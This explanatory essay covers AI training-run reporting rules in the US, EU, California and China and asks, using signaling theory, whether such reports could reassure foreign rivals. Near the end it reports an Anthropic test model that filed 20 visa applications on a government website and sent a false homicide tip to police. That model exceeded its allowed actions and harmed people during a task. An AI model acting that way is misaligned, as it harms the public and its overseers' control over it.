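# Government reporting of large AI training runs as a signal to foreign rivals

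## What governments ask AI developers to report, and who sees it

Some governments require companies that build advanced AI models to tell a public authority what they are training, how they protect it, or what risks they have found. The United States introduced such a requirement by executive order in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's requirement has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. China's registry of algorithms, which has run since 2022, works on a rather different basis.

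These reporting rules serve domestic purposes. In the US and Europe, officials mainly want early notice of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. But large training runs also interest rivals abroad, meaning foreign states and competing developers that set their own pace partly by what they believe others are building. If a rival were confident that the other side was holding back, it might hold back too. Most of the reports are secret, though, and whether they can give a rival that confidence depends first on what developers report and to whom.

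### Training runs and compute thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. Chips process text through the model as tokens (words or parts of words), compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models, tens of thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months.

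All of it is arithmetic, so the natural measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A developer can estimate the total before the run begins, from two quantities it has to choose anyway:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

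The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the correction takes about four more.

Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The same rule gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches a worked example from the European Commission's guidance that PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reported.

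Several laws contain a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model belongs to the EU's most heavily regulated class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The threshold is 10^26 in both the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) and the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. At 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the example model is 10 percent below the American thresholds but nine times the EU's, so its developer would have to notify the European Commission.

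With just under 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the run would cross the 10^26 threshold. California also counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adapts a finished model), so a model can start below the threshold and cross it months later.

A second way to estimate the total uses the number of chips, the hours they ran and the speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, again according to PPC Land, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, or half the H100's theoretical maximum. At the same rate, 20,000 of these chips would need about three and a half months to train the one-trillion-parameter model. An outsider who knows nothing about a model's parameters or data might still make a fair guess of the total from the size of the data center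 and how long it was busy.

Regulators set thresholds by training computation, even though the concern is what a model can do, partly because a developer can estimate the computation before the model exists to be tested. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that listing every relevant capability is not feasible, whereas training computation combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The same guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation, so the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the thresholds as the technology changes. The Commission's short guide, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists the 10^25 threshold as under review.

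*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found that by June 2025 a dozen developers had disclosed 33 models that reached the EU threshold. Far fewer were above 10^26. Rijo also writes that legislators like computation because it is easy to count and hard to fake. It is easy to count, but whether it is hard to fake depends on who does the counting, since a regulator who has only the developer's own estimate has no separate count to check it against. California's legislature seems to have noticed this problem. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions, to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model falls under them.

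### Filing, publication, sharing and verification

"Transparency" is a loose word in this field. It can refer to any of four acts, and a rival gets something different from each.

The most basic form of reporting is a filing, a document that a developer must submit to a public authority, which need not share it further. In the EU, the recipient is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers must submit their documents through an online platform, EU SEND, which keeps them confidential according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, developers have two weeks to notify the AI Office after a model meets the legal test or after they learn that it will. The law firm Freshfields notes that the notice, which includes an estimate of the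 computation, may therefore be due before training has finished.

Foreign rivals can read whatever AI developers publish. SB 53 is the clearest case of a law that requires both public and confidential reporting. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must post a safety framework on its website explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model above the threshold, it must also post a report summarizing its risk assessments for that model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses inside the company. These summaries are confidential, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. Because they may cover models that nobody outside the company has seen, they would be much more useful than the public reports to a rival trying to anticipate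 what is coming next.

An authority may also share a filing with another government without publishing it. In EU law, *Article 78*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. California's law lets state officials send incident reports to the federal government but names no foreign recipient. Of the four acts, only sharing could, at least on paper, give a rival government a filing that stays secret from everyone else.

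Verification is harder because it means checking a developer's statement against evidence the developer does not control, for instance by inspecting the data center or comparing the claimed computation with electricity records. On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests show that the office is active, but they do not quite amount to verification, because the answers are more statements from the same companies and still need to be checked against independent evidence.

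California has a similar gap between principle and practice. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to check what they say. They also say the state will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. In November 2026 a state report recommended compulsory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor had recently signed a bill that creates a framework for independent verification organizations, but compulsory testing and verification is still a proposal.

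Verifying information is separate from publishing it. An inspector could confirm every figure in a filing without publishing anything, and a company can publish a safety report that nobody has checked.

### Four regimes side by side

The American order, Executive Order 14110, required the most information about training itself. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing the most capable models or had shown an intent to. These companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the trained model's parameters, how the parameters were protected, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a 10^26-operation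 training run in under twelve days at constant full speed. The reporting section did not require any of this information to be published.

China requires providers to register services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and it sets no compute threshold. The requirement covers recommendation feeds as well as chatbots.

| Regime | Trigger | What developers file | Recipient | What outsiders can see | Status in December 2026 |
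|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences); very large clusters | Current and planned training, security measures, test results; cluster location and capacity | Federal government, through the Department of Commerce | The text of the order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Notice that a model meets the test; serious incidents | AI Office | A list of these models, which the Commission must publish; summaries of training content | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
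| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks; reports on released models; anonymized incident totals due yearly from 2027 | In force; state report proposes wider duties |
| China's algorithm registry | Public services able to sway opinion or mobilize people | Type and purpose of the algorithm, with a self-assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Short public entries naming the provider and describing the algorithm | In force since 2022 |

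European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the EU's rules on general-purpose models and the article on confidentiality both began to apply on August 2, 2025, a year before enforcement. Developers whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Rijo reports that in March 2026 New York adopted the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test as California, and Ziosi and colleagues mention a similar framework in Illinois.

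The regimes differ as much in when developers must report as in how secret the reports are. The American order required developers to report their plans. Developers must notify the EU once they know that a model will cross the threshold. California requires no filing when a training run starts, and the public report it requires on a model can wait until the day of release, when a rival can try out the model.

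### What a rival would need to know

A government or the head of an AI company might consider delaying, shrinking or not starting a training run that they could carry out. This restraint would mean falling behind if a rival carried on, so the decision-maker would first want to know whether the rival has a large run under way, how large it is, and what the rival plans next.

Under the 2023 order, the US government asked American companies almost exactly these questions. Neither the Chinese government nor competing American labs had a right to see the answers. In Europe, a rival can expect to see at most a model's name on a list, and the Commission must protect trade secrets even in that list.

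There were good reasons for the secrecy, and they are stronger the more a filing would resolve a rival's doubts. Under the order, the same record that would have shown a rival what was in training also described the physical and digital defenses around it, and cluster owners had to give locations. Those details would have been very useful to a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model. SB 53 likewise allows companies to redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

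A rival government can read only the law and whatever the developers publish, though it knows that officials on the other side hold reports it cannot see.

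## When a rival can learn from a report it never sees

A rival that cannot read a filing can still draw conclusions from knowing that a government requires it. Economists and political scientists have worked out when such indirect evidence should change someone's mind, writing mostly about job applicants, salesmen and armies. Their reasoning applies fairly well to training runs.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

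A government can privately assure a rival that it plans no larger training run, but it could give the same assurance if it were about to start one. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries as AI grows more powerful, gives private diplomatic assurances as the standard example.

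Non-binding statements can be useful between people who want the same thing. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can trust each other's hand signals, because neither wants a crash. But a government that would gain if its rival slowed down has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise.

A signal is an observable act from which others infer something they cannot observe. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked out when that inference is sound, using the example of an employer who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. Spence used "signal" only for things a person can change, such as education, and called fixed traits indices. By that test, a country's land area is an index, but a reporting duty is a signal because a government can decide whether to impose one.

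In Spence's example there are two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. Suppose the level is 1.5 units. A less productive worker who studied would earn 2 and spend 1.5, leaving 0.5, so it is better to skip the education and earn 1. A more productive worker who studies spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so studying is worthwhile. The employer therefore identifies every worker correctly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Any required level between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

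Education works as a signal only because it costs one kind of worker more than the other. If it cost both kinds half a unit of pay, both would study, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. So a signal can be very expensive and still be uninformative. Here, a costly signal means one that would be more expensive for an actor without the intention it conveys.

A rival can learn from a reporting duty without seeing the reports only if the duty would burden a government set on racing more than one willing to hold back. It might, because filings can leak and they give cautious officials something specific to object to. But the paperwork takes about the same effort under either government.

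Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea of costly signals to relations between states and distinguished two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as a troop mobilization. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish them if they don't follow through. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to make its threats of war believable.

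A reporting duty involves a small sunk cost and a limited commitment. The government pays for an office that can receive and read the filings, and repealing the duty would be public and embarrassing. But the duty doesn't commit anyone to restraint. A developer can report an enormous training run on time and in full, then carry it out without anyone breaking a promise.

### Why reassurance is harder than it looks

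A state reassures a rival by making it more confident that the state will show restraint if the rival does. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. For example, scrapping some of its missiles endangers a state if the other side takes advantage, but a state that wants lasting cooperation has more reason to accept that danger than one that hopes to exploit its rival. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

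Unlike scrapping missiles, filing secret reports with its own government exposes a country to very little risk from abroad. On Kydd's reasoning, a racing state could therefore require such reports almost as readily as a restrained one.

A newer argument points the other way. *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, by Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, argues that domestic policies are often better than arms reductions for building trust between rival countries. Such policies can help show a state's intentions abroad without leaving it open to exploitation, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. In the 1980s, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents and relaxed censorship largely for domestic reasons, and Western leaders still took this as evidence that they could deal with him.

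A rival can infer restraint from a reporting duty only if governments that want to monitor AI developers at home also tend to be ones that would hold back from racing foreign rivals. That seems plausible, but the link is loose, because a government that meant to race would also want to know what its companies were training.

Patell and Guest are more pessimistic about up-front costs. They use "restraint" differently from how it is used here, to mean that a country would not use AI to threaten another's survival even if it could, but their reasoning about costs still applies. A state on its way to overwhelming superiority wants its adversaries to stay calm, whether its intentions are peaceful or aggressive. The aggressive state gains more from their calm, because it also gets the chance to dominate them later. It will therefore accept any fixed cost that a peaceful state would, so accepting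 the cost reveals nothing about its intentions. The same is true of fixed costs that fall due in the future. Only a cost that depends on later behavior could distinguish the two, and it would have to exceed what the aggressive state hopes to gain.

They add that intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power, so even an honest signal goes out of date. Patell and Guest assume an extreme prize. If the prize is a few months' lead in a commercial market, a racing government has less reason to make sacrifices to hide that it is racing, and a modest sacrifice might reveal more about its intentions.

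### Facts that a rival can check

Sometimes a sender can hand over the facts themselves, in a form the receiver can check. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. The sender can stay silent but cannot lie without being caught.

A seller with poor goods cannot keep buyers guessing by staying quiet, because buyers conclude that any information he withholds is unfavorable to his product. Milgrom (1979) showed this in *Good News and Bad News*, and the economist Sanford Grossman published a similar result in 1981.

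Suppose there are ten used cars, rated from 1 to 10, each with an inspection certificate that its owner can show or hide. If all the owners hid their certificates, buyers would assume the average rating, 5.5, and pay accordingly. Owners of cars rated 6 or higher would then do better by showing theirs. The remaining cars average 3, so the owners of the 4 and the 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain by showing a certificate, and buyers assume that any car without one is the worst.

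The argument holds only if buyers know that the owner has a certificate, buyers can check it, and the owner loses little by showing it. The last condition tends not to hold for training runs, because even a very restrained developer has trade secrets and security to protect. The law may also remove the choice of whether to disclose. When an authority has to keep every filing confidential, a rival can conclude nothing from the fact that a particular one stays secret.

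When a government requires developers to report large training runs, a rival knows that the report exists. Without that duty, a developer could plausibly say that it had never added up the computation or written down its plans. If the two sides later negotiate, the rival can ask for one figure from the report, or perhaps only whether the total exceeded a threshold. A refusal would be hard to explain on security grounds and would look like bad news. The rival can draw that inference only if somebody is free to show the report and chooses not to.

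### What "Decoding Intentions" says about domestic rules

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down or fails to keep its word. This definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender incurs whether or not it keeps its word, but the report covers both, along with two other kinds of costly signal.

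| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI | Nearest equivalent in a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a commitment | Public policy statements; commitments to test models | Embarrassment if the government repeals the duty |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms; testing facilities | Setting up an office to receive filings |
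| Installment costs | In the future | Sustained verification; tools that account for the use of chips in data centers | Preparing and reading new filings each year |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with some of the cost recoverable through later conduct | More interpretable models; participation in standards | None that is obvious |

Domestic rules count as sunk costs. CSET's own examples include licensing and registration requirements, and a duty to report training runs closely resembles both. This classification creates a problem, because Patell and Guest think sunk costs are the kind an aggressive state would copy. The government hopes to look restrained, but developers bear much of the cost of preparing filings, and that cost is small for a company that can afford a very large training run.

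CSET's three case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' decisions about releasing language models. The third is the closest to restraint between competing firms. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, which gave up time in the market and showed some willingness to avoid a rush. Competitors could see that, but they could not have seen a confidential notice that Anthropic had finished training a model.

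The report warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread a signal if they lack the context to judge it. Some signals are also unintentional. For example, American talk of democratic AI could alienate partners who do not share those principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that governments have to decide not only whether to reveal a capability, but also how and through which channels.

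*Decoding Intentions* came out in October 2023, the month of President Biden's executive order. In December Owen Daniels, who co-wrote it, published an article about the order in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. CSET's notice of the article, *Costly signaling* (2023), describes it as stressing the importance of clear signals in AI policy. The order was written mainly for domestic purposes, but by December it had become part of a discussion about what governments convey to each other.

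### A worked example with invented numbers

Once a rival has put probabilities on its suspicions, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to change its opinion. All the numbers in this example are invented, and intelligence analysts would dispute every one of them.

Suppose the rival at first thinks there is a 30% chance that the other state is restrained, meaning it will hold back if the rival does, and a 70% chance that it is racing. The state then passes a reporting law. The rival thinks a restrained state would have a 60% chance of passing such a law and a racing state a 40% chance.

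Picture 1,000 possible states that match what the rival knows at the start. Of these, 300 are restrained and 700 are racing. The law passes in 180 of the restrained states (60% of 300) and in 280 of the racing ones (40% of 700). After seeing the law, the rival knows it is dealing with one of these 460 states, and 180 of them are restrained:

chance of restraint after the law = 180 / (180 + 280) ≈ 39%

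The law has raised the rival's estimate of restraint, but the rival still thinks racing is more likely. If it would slow down only when the odds of restraint were at least even, its behavior does not change. For the law alone to raise its estimate from 30% to 50%, the rival would have to believe that a restrained state was about 2.3 times as likely as a racing one to pass the law, instead of 1.5 times.

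Next, a developer submits its first filing to a ministry that keeps it secret. The rival has expected this since the law passed, and it cannot see whether the filing describes a huge training run or none. It therefore cannot tell which of the 460 states it is facing, and its estimate stays at 39%.

Now suppose the filing is public and the rival can check it, and it shows no training run above the threshold. The rival thinks that a restrained state with the law would produce such a filing with probability 0.9. For a racing state the figure is 0.2, since it might be between runs or might have found a way around the check. That leaves 162 restrained states and 56 racing ones:

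chance of restraint after the checked filing = 162 / (162 + 56) ≈ 74%

The published filing raises the rival's estimate that the state is restrained far more than the law did, because a racing state would find the filing much harder to produce. The same numbers also illustrate the strength of Milgrom's argument. If the rival expected such a filing and none appeared, it would be left with 18 restrained states and 224 racing ones, and its estimate would fall to about 7%. A missing filing has this effect only where the state could have published one. Where the law keeps all filings secret, the rival sees nothing from either kind of state, and its estimate stays at 39%.

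Even the small gain from the law depends on how the rival interprets it. A suspicious government might think that a racing state is more likely than a restrained one to demand information from its AI companies, perhaps to direct them. If the original probabilities were swapped, so that a restrained state had a 0.4 chance of passing the law and a racing state 0.6, the law would lower the rival's estimate that the state is restrained from 30% to 22%.

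### Six premises behind the case for reassurance

A reporting duty could plausibly reassure a rival, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage makes part of the case in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He argues that countries and companies will cut corners on safety if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, and he lists domestic regulation as one part of a solution. He also points out that a legal requirement to share information protects a company from the commercial risk of being the only one to share it.

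A defender of reporting could also argue that a duty to report gives officials the early warning they would need to delay a large training run. It makes developers write down figures they might otherwise have kept vague, and false figures can bring penalties. If a few of those figures become public, a rival can compare them with its own estimates from satellite pictures and chip sales. When they match, the rival has some reason to believe that the figures it cannot see are honest too. Repeated matches over several years might give it a good deal of confidence.

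For all of this to work, six things have to be true:

1. The duty will last.
2. Its recipient is someone the rival can believe.
3. Some of what developers file becomes visible.
4. The rival reads the duty as restraint.
5. Filings are true and cover the training runs that matter.
6. Better information makes the rival slow down.

The six premises partly depend on each other. For instance, a rival that can check a published filing for itself need not care much who received it. But all six must be true, and if each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were true would be only about a quarter.

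A rival that slows down gives up months of work, so it has to expect the reporting duty to outlast its delay. The duty need not be permanent, as Patell and Guest note that reassurance may only have to last until the strategic situation changes. But a later government can repeal the duty, and foreigners know it. *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*, from Oxford's politics department, reports that rising polarization in the United States undermines confidence abroad in American commitments, including nuclear guarantees, whichever party is in power.

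A regulator that receives a report can question the developer and compare its answers with those of other companies, so a rival might reasonably trust the regulator's word more than the company's. But the regulator usually works for the government whose intentions are in doubt. A suspicious rival may not see the company as separate from that government either, and would then see a filing as a message from one part of the state to another. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google DeepMind. The military researchers treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

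Some information is public, such as California's safety frameworks and the EU's list of models, but it rarely includes the details that would most reassure a rival. Brundage treats this as a basic difficulty, because disclosing the information needed to show that an AI project is harmless may compromise the project's security, or someone's privacy or intellectual property.

The rival also has to draw the right conclusion from the reporting requirement. It may well see a government that questions its AI companies as more cautious than one that doesn't, but governments require filings for many reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that information control was a central goal of China's three main regulations on algorithms and AI, all of which require developers to file with the country's algorithm registry. An American official who knew this might see the registry as evidence of censorship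 and learn nothing from it about the pace of Chinese AI development.

The premise about truth and coverage is well supported on truth but less so on coverage. A large training run involves many people, any of whom might expose a false filing, but an accurate filing about one run does not show that there are no others. Patell and Guest separate two things an adversary would have to verify about a country's AI: that the systems it knows about are what they appear to be, and that there are no highly capable systems it does not know about. Verifying the second might require something as intrusive as tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Brundage gives the example of a secret data center, above the reporting threshold, built from black-market chips. Its owner would presumably not file a report.

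Finally, the rival has to respond to good news by slowing down. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes why it might. Even well-intentioned companies may be unable to adopt better practices while their competitors do not, and signals of cooperative intent can make it less risky to go first. Brundage similarly argues that it is easier to prioritize safety when others are taking precautions too. This assumes that the rival is racing out of fear. If it is racing to win, it will see a convincing report that the other side has paused as a chance to pull ahead.

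## Whether the duty lasts: the 2023 US executive order and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had given the Department of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty, so American developers were subject to it for slightly less than a year.

The reporting duty was short-lived compared with the decisions it might influence. If a rival had put off a large training run for six months in September 2024, partly because American companies had to report theirs, the duty would have ended before the six months were up.

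### What companies had to report

The Biden Administration applied the duty to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were very good at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to be. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

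In practice, a company had to report a model if its training compute crossed one of the order's thresholds. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was only 10^23. At the speed in the earlier H100 example, 20,000 chips could reach the lower threshold in under three hours. A project that small would not show up in satellite images or electricity records, so a foreign government would have had little chance of learning about it except from the company's filing.

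The threshold for reporting a computing cluster was much higher. Reaching it takes roughly 100,000 H100s in a single data center, joined by very fast connections. A company that used 20,000 H100s for a training run of 10^26 operations would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

Companies had to report on an ongoing basis. Until the government issued guidance on safety tests, they had to hand over any test results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A separate provision covered foreign customers of American cloud providers.

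All the thresholds were provisional. The Secretary of Commerce was to replace them after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and then to update them regularly. Regular updates made technical sense because a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. But a later secretary could also have raised the thresholds until hardly any company had to report, without anyone repealing the order.

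### Emergency powers as a legal basis

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report training runs. Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defense. One section allows the government to demand information from companies, and refusing can lead to a fine for the company or prison for its executives. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey defense suppliers.

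Republicans in Congress and some business groups objected that Biden was stretching a law about wartime production to regulate a civilian technology. The administration's defenders could answer that the order asked companies for information, which the Act plainly allows, and did not tell them what to build. The objection still had some force, because surveys of suppliers are usually occasional and Biden wanted companies to keep reporting indefinitely. No court settled the matter before the repeal.

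The choice of law affected how long a rival could expect the duty to last. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and when Biden signed the order, they were due to expire at the end of September 2025. So even if the next president had kept the order, Congress would have had to renew its legal basis within two years of the signing.

The Act is also why the filings were secret. Executive Order 14110 contained no confidentiality clause for them, but the Act bars officials from disclosing information that a company asks them to keep confidential, and officials who willfully disclose it can go to prison. The only exception is that the president may release the information after determining that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. In principle, a president who wanted to reassure a rival might have been able to show it a figure from a filing, but a foreign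 government had no right to ask for one and no reason to expect it.

### The rule that Commerce never finished

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, carried out a pilot survey that year. It did not publish the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies, if any, reported a training run above the threshold.

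On September 11, 2024, the bureau proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have had to notify it every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a very large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about training plans, security, control of the model's parameters and test results, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

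The six-month horizon made this the most useful reporting duty to a rival that any government has proposed. American officials would have learned about large runs before they began, while there was still time to negotiate over them. Foreign governments could read the proposal, so they would have known that Washington would get this information.

A rival could also see that the duty would require little work. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours of work a year. Shared among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. This is a negligible expense for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so the rule would hardly have counted as a costly signal.

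The bureau took comments until October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and never issued a final rule. Republicans had already promised in their July platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation. From then on, foreign governments could see that the duty might well end in January.

Trump revoked the order as one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda on a single list, most of which had nothing to do with AI, so a rival could learn little from the revocation about American plans for large training runs. It could learn more from an order Trump signed three days later, in which he made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" and told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order.

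### From a duty to an invitation

For the next sixteen months, the federal government relied mainly on agreements with individual companies. On May 5, 2026, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed.

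Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order invites, but does not require, companies to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order applies to "covered frontier models", a term it left for agencies to define by August 1, using a classified process that measures a model's skill at cyber operations.

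A rival can learn even less from this than from Biden's order. The text is public, but the process for deciding which models count is classified, so an outsider cannot work out which companies the government has invited. A company that says nothing may have declined or taken part quietly. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers refuse or if officials define the models too narrowly. It adds that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the results.

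The orders also differ in timing, since Biden required companies to report planned training and the 2026 order concerns models that already exist. When officials' 30 days begin, the developer has already finished the run that a rival would have wanted to know about. A government may learn a great deal about the model's hacking ability in those 30 days, but it can no longer delay the training.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A foreign reader who looked only at the voluntary scheme would therefore underestimate the government's power over AI companies and its willingness to use it, at least when it saw a security threat.

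Foreign readers study these documents. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published an analysis of a national security memorandum that Trump signed three days after Executive Order 14409, drawing on commentary by American experts. The Congressional Research Service describes that memorandum as guidance on accelerating the use of AI for national security. Neither the order's request to inspect new models nor the memorandum's instruction to use them would suggest to a reader that the United States meant to train fewer.

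### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, after a series of security breaches by AI models, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies. He also signed another executive order that day, which mostly concerned terminology. It directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

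The companies' promises were in a separate document. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), to bring in independent auditors, and to have a board-level committee review internal reports on their safety controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

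As a signal, the accord is close to cheap talk, and the reports it describes go to each company's own board. Its one advantage over a confidential filing is that everyone knows who signed. Competitors would notice if a company publicly withdrew or an auditor resigned in protest.

Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

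The task force took a harder line within two weeks. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Philadelphia police separately said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The task force responded on October 9 that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, a process its leaders called "not optional." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

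The statement cited no penalty or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. It is unclear whether it created any legal duty. A company that ignored it would have angered the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a leader of the task force, and that may be a stronger incentive than a modest fine. A foreign government would find such pressure much harder to assess than a law, because it depends on who holds those posts and how angry they are.

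Yet outsiders could see more of this episode than of anything filed under Biden. The task force demanded "full transparency" toward the public as well as the victims, and Anthropic published a report on the incidents the same day. Competitors learned that the company had been running an unreleased model with enough freedom to fill in government forms, but not how large the model was or what Anthropic planned to train next.

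The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and similar problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

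The approach changed again on November 12, when the task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least 12 months, hoping to encourage companies to report. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, called this a turnaround from the threats of the month before. She learned of the advice from an official who asked not to be named because the meeting was not public.

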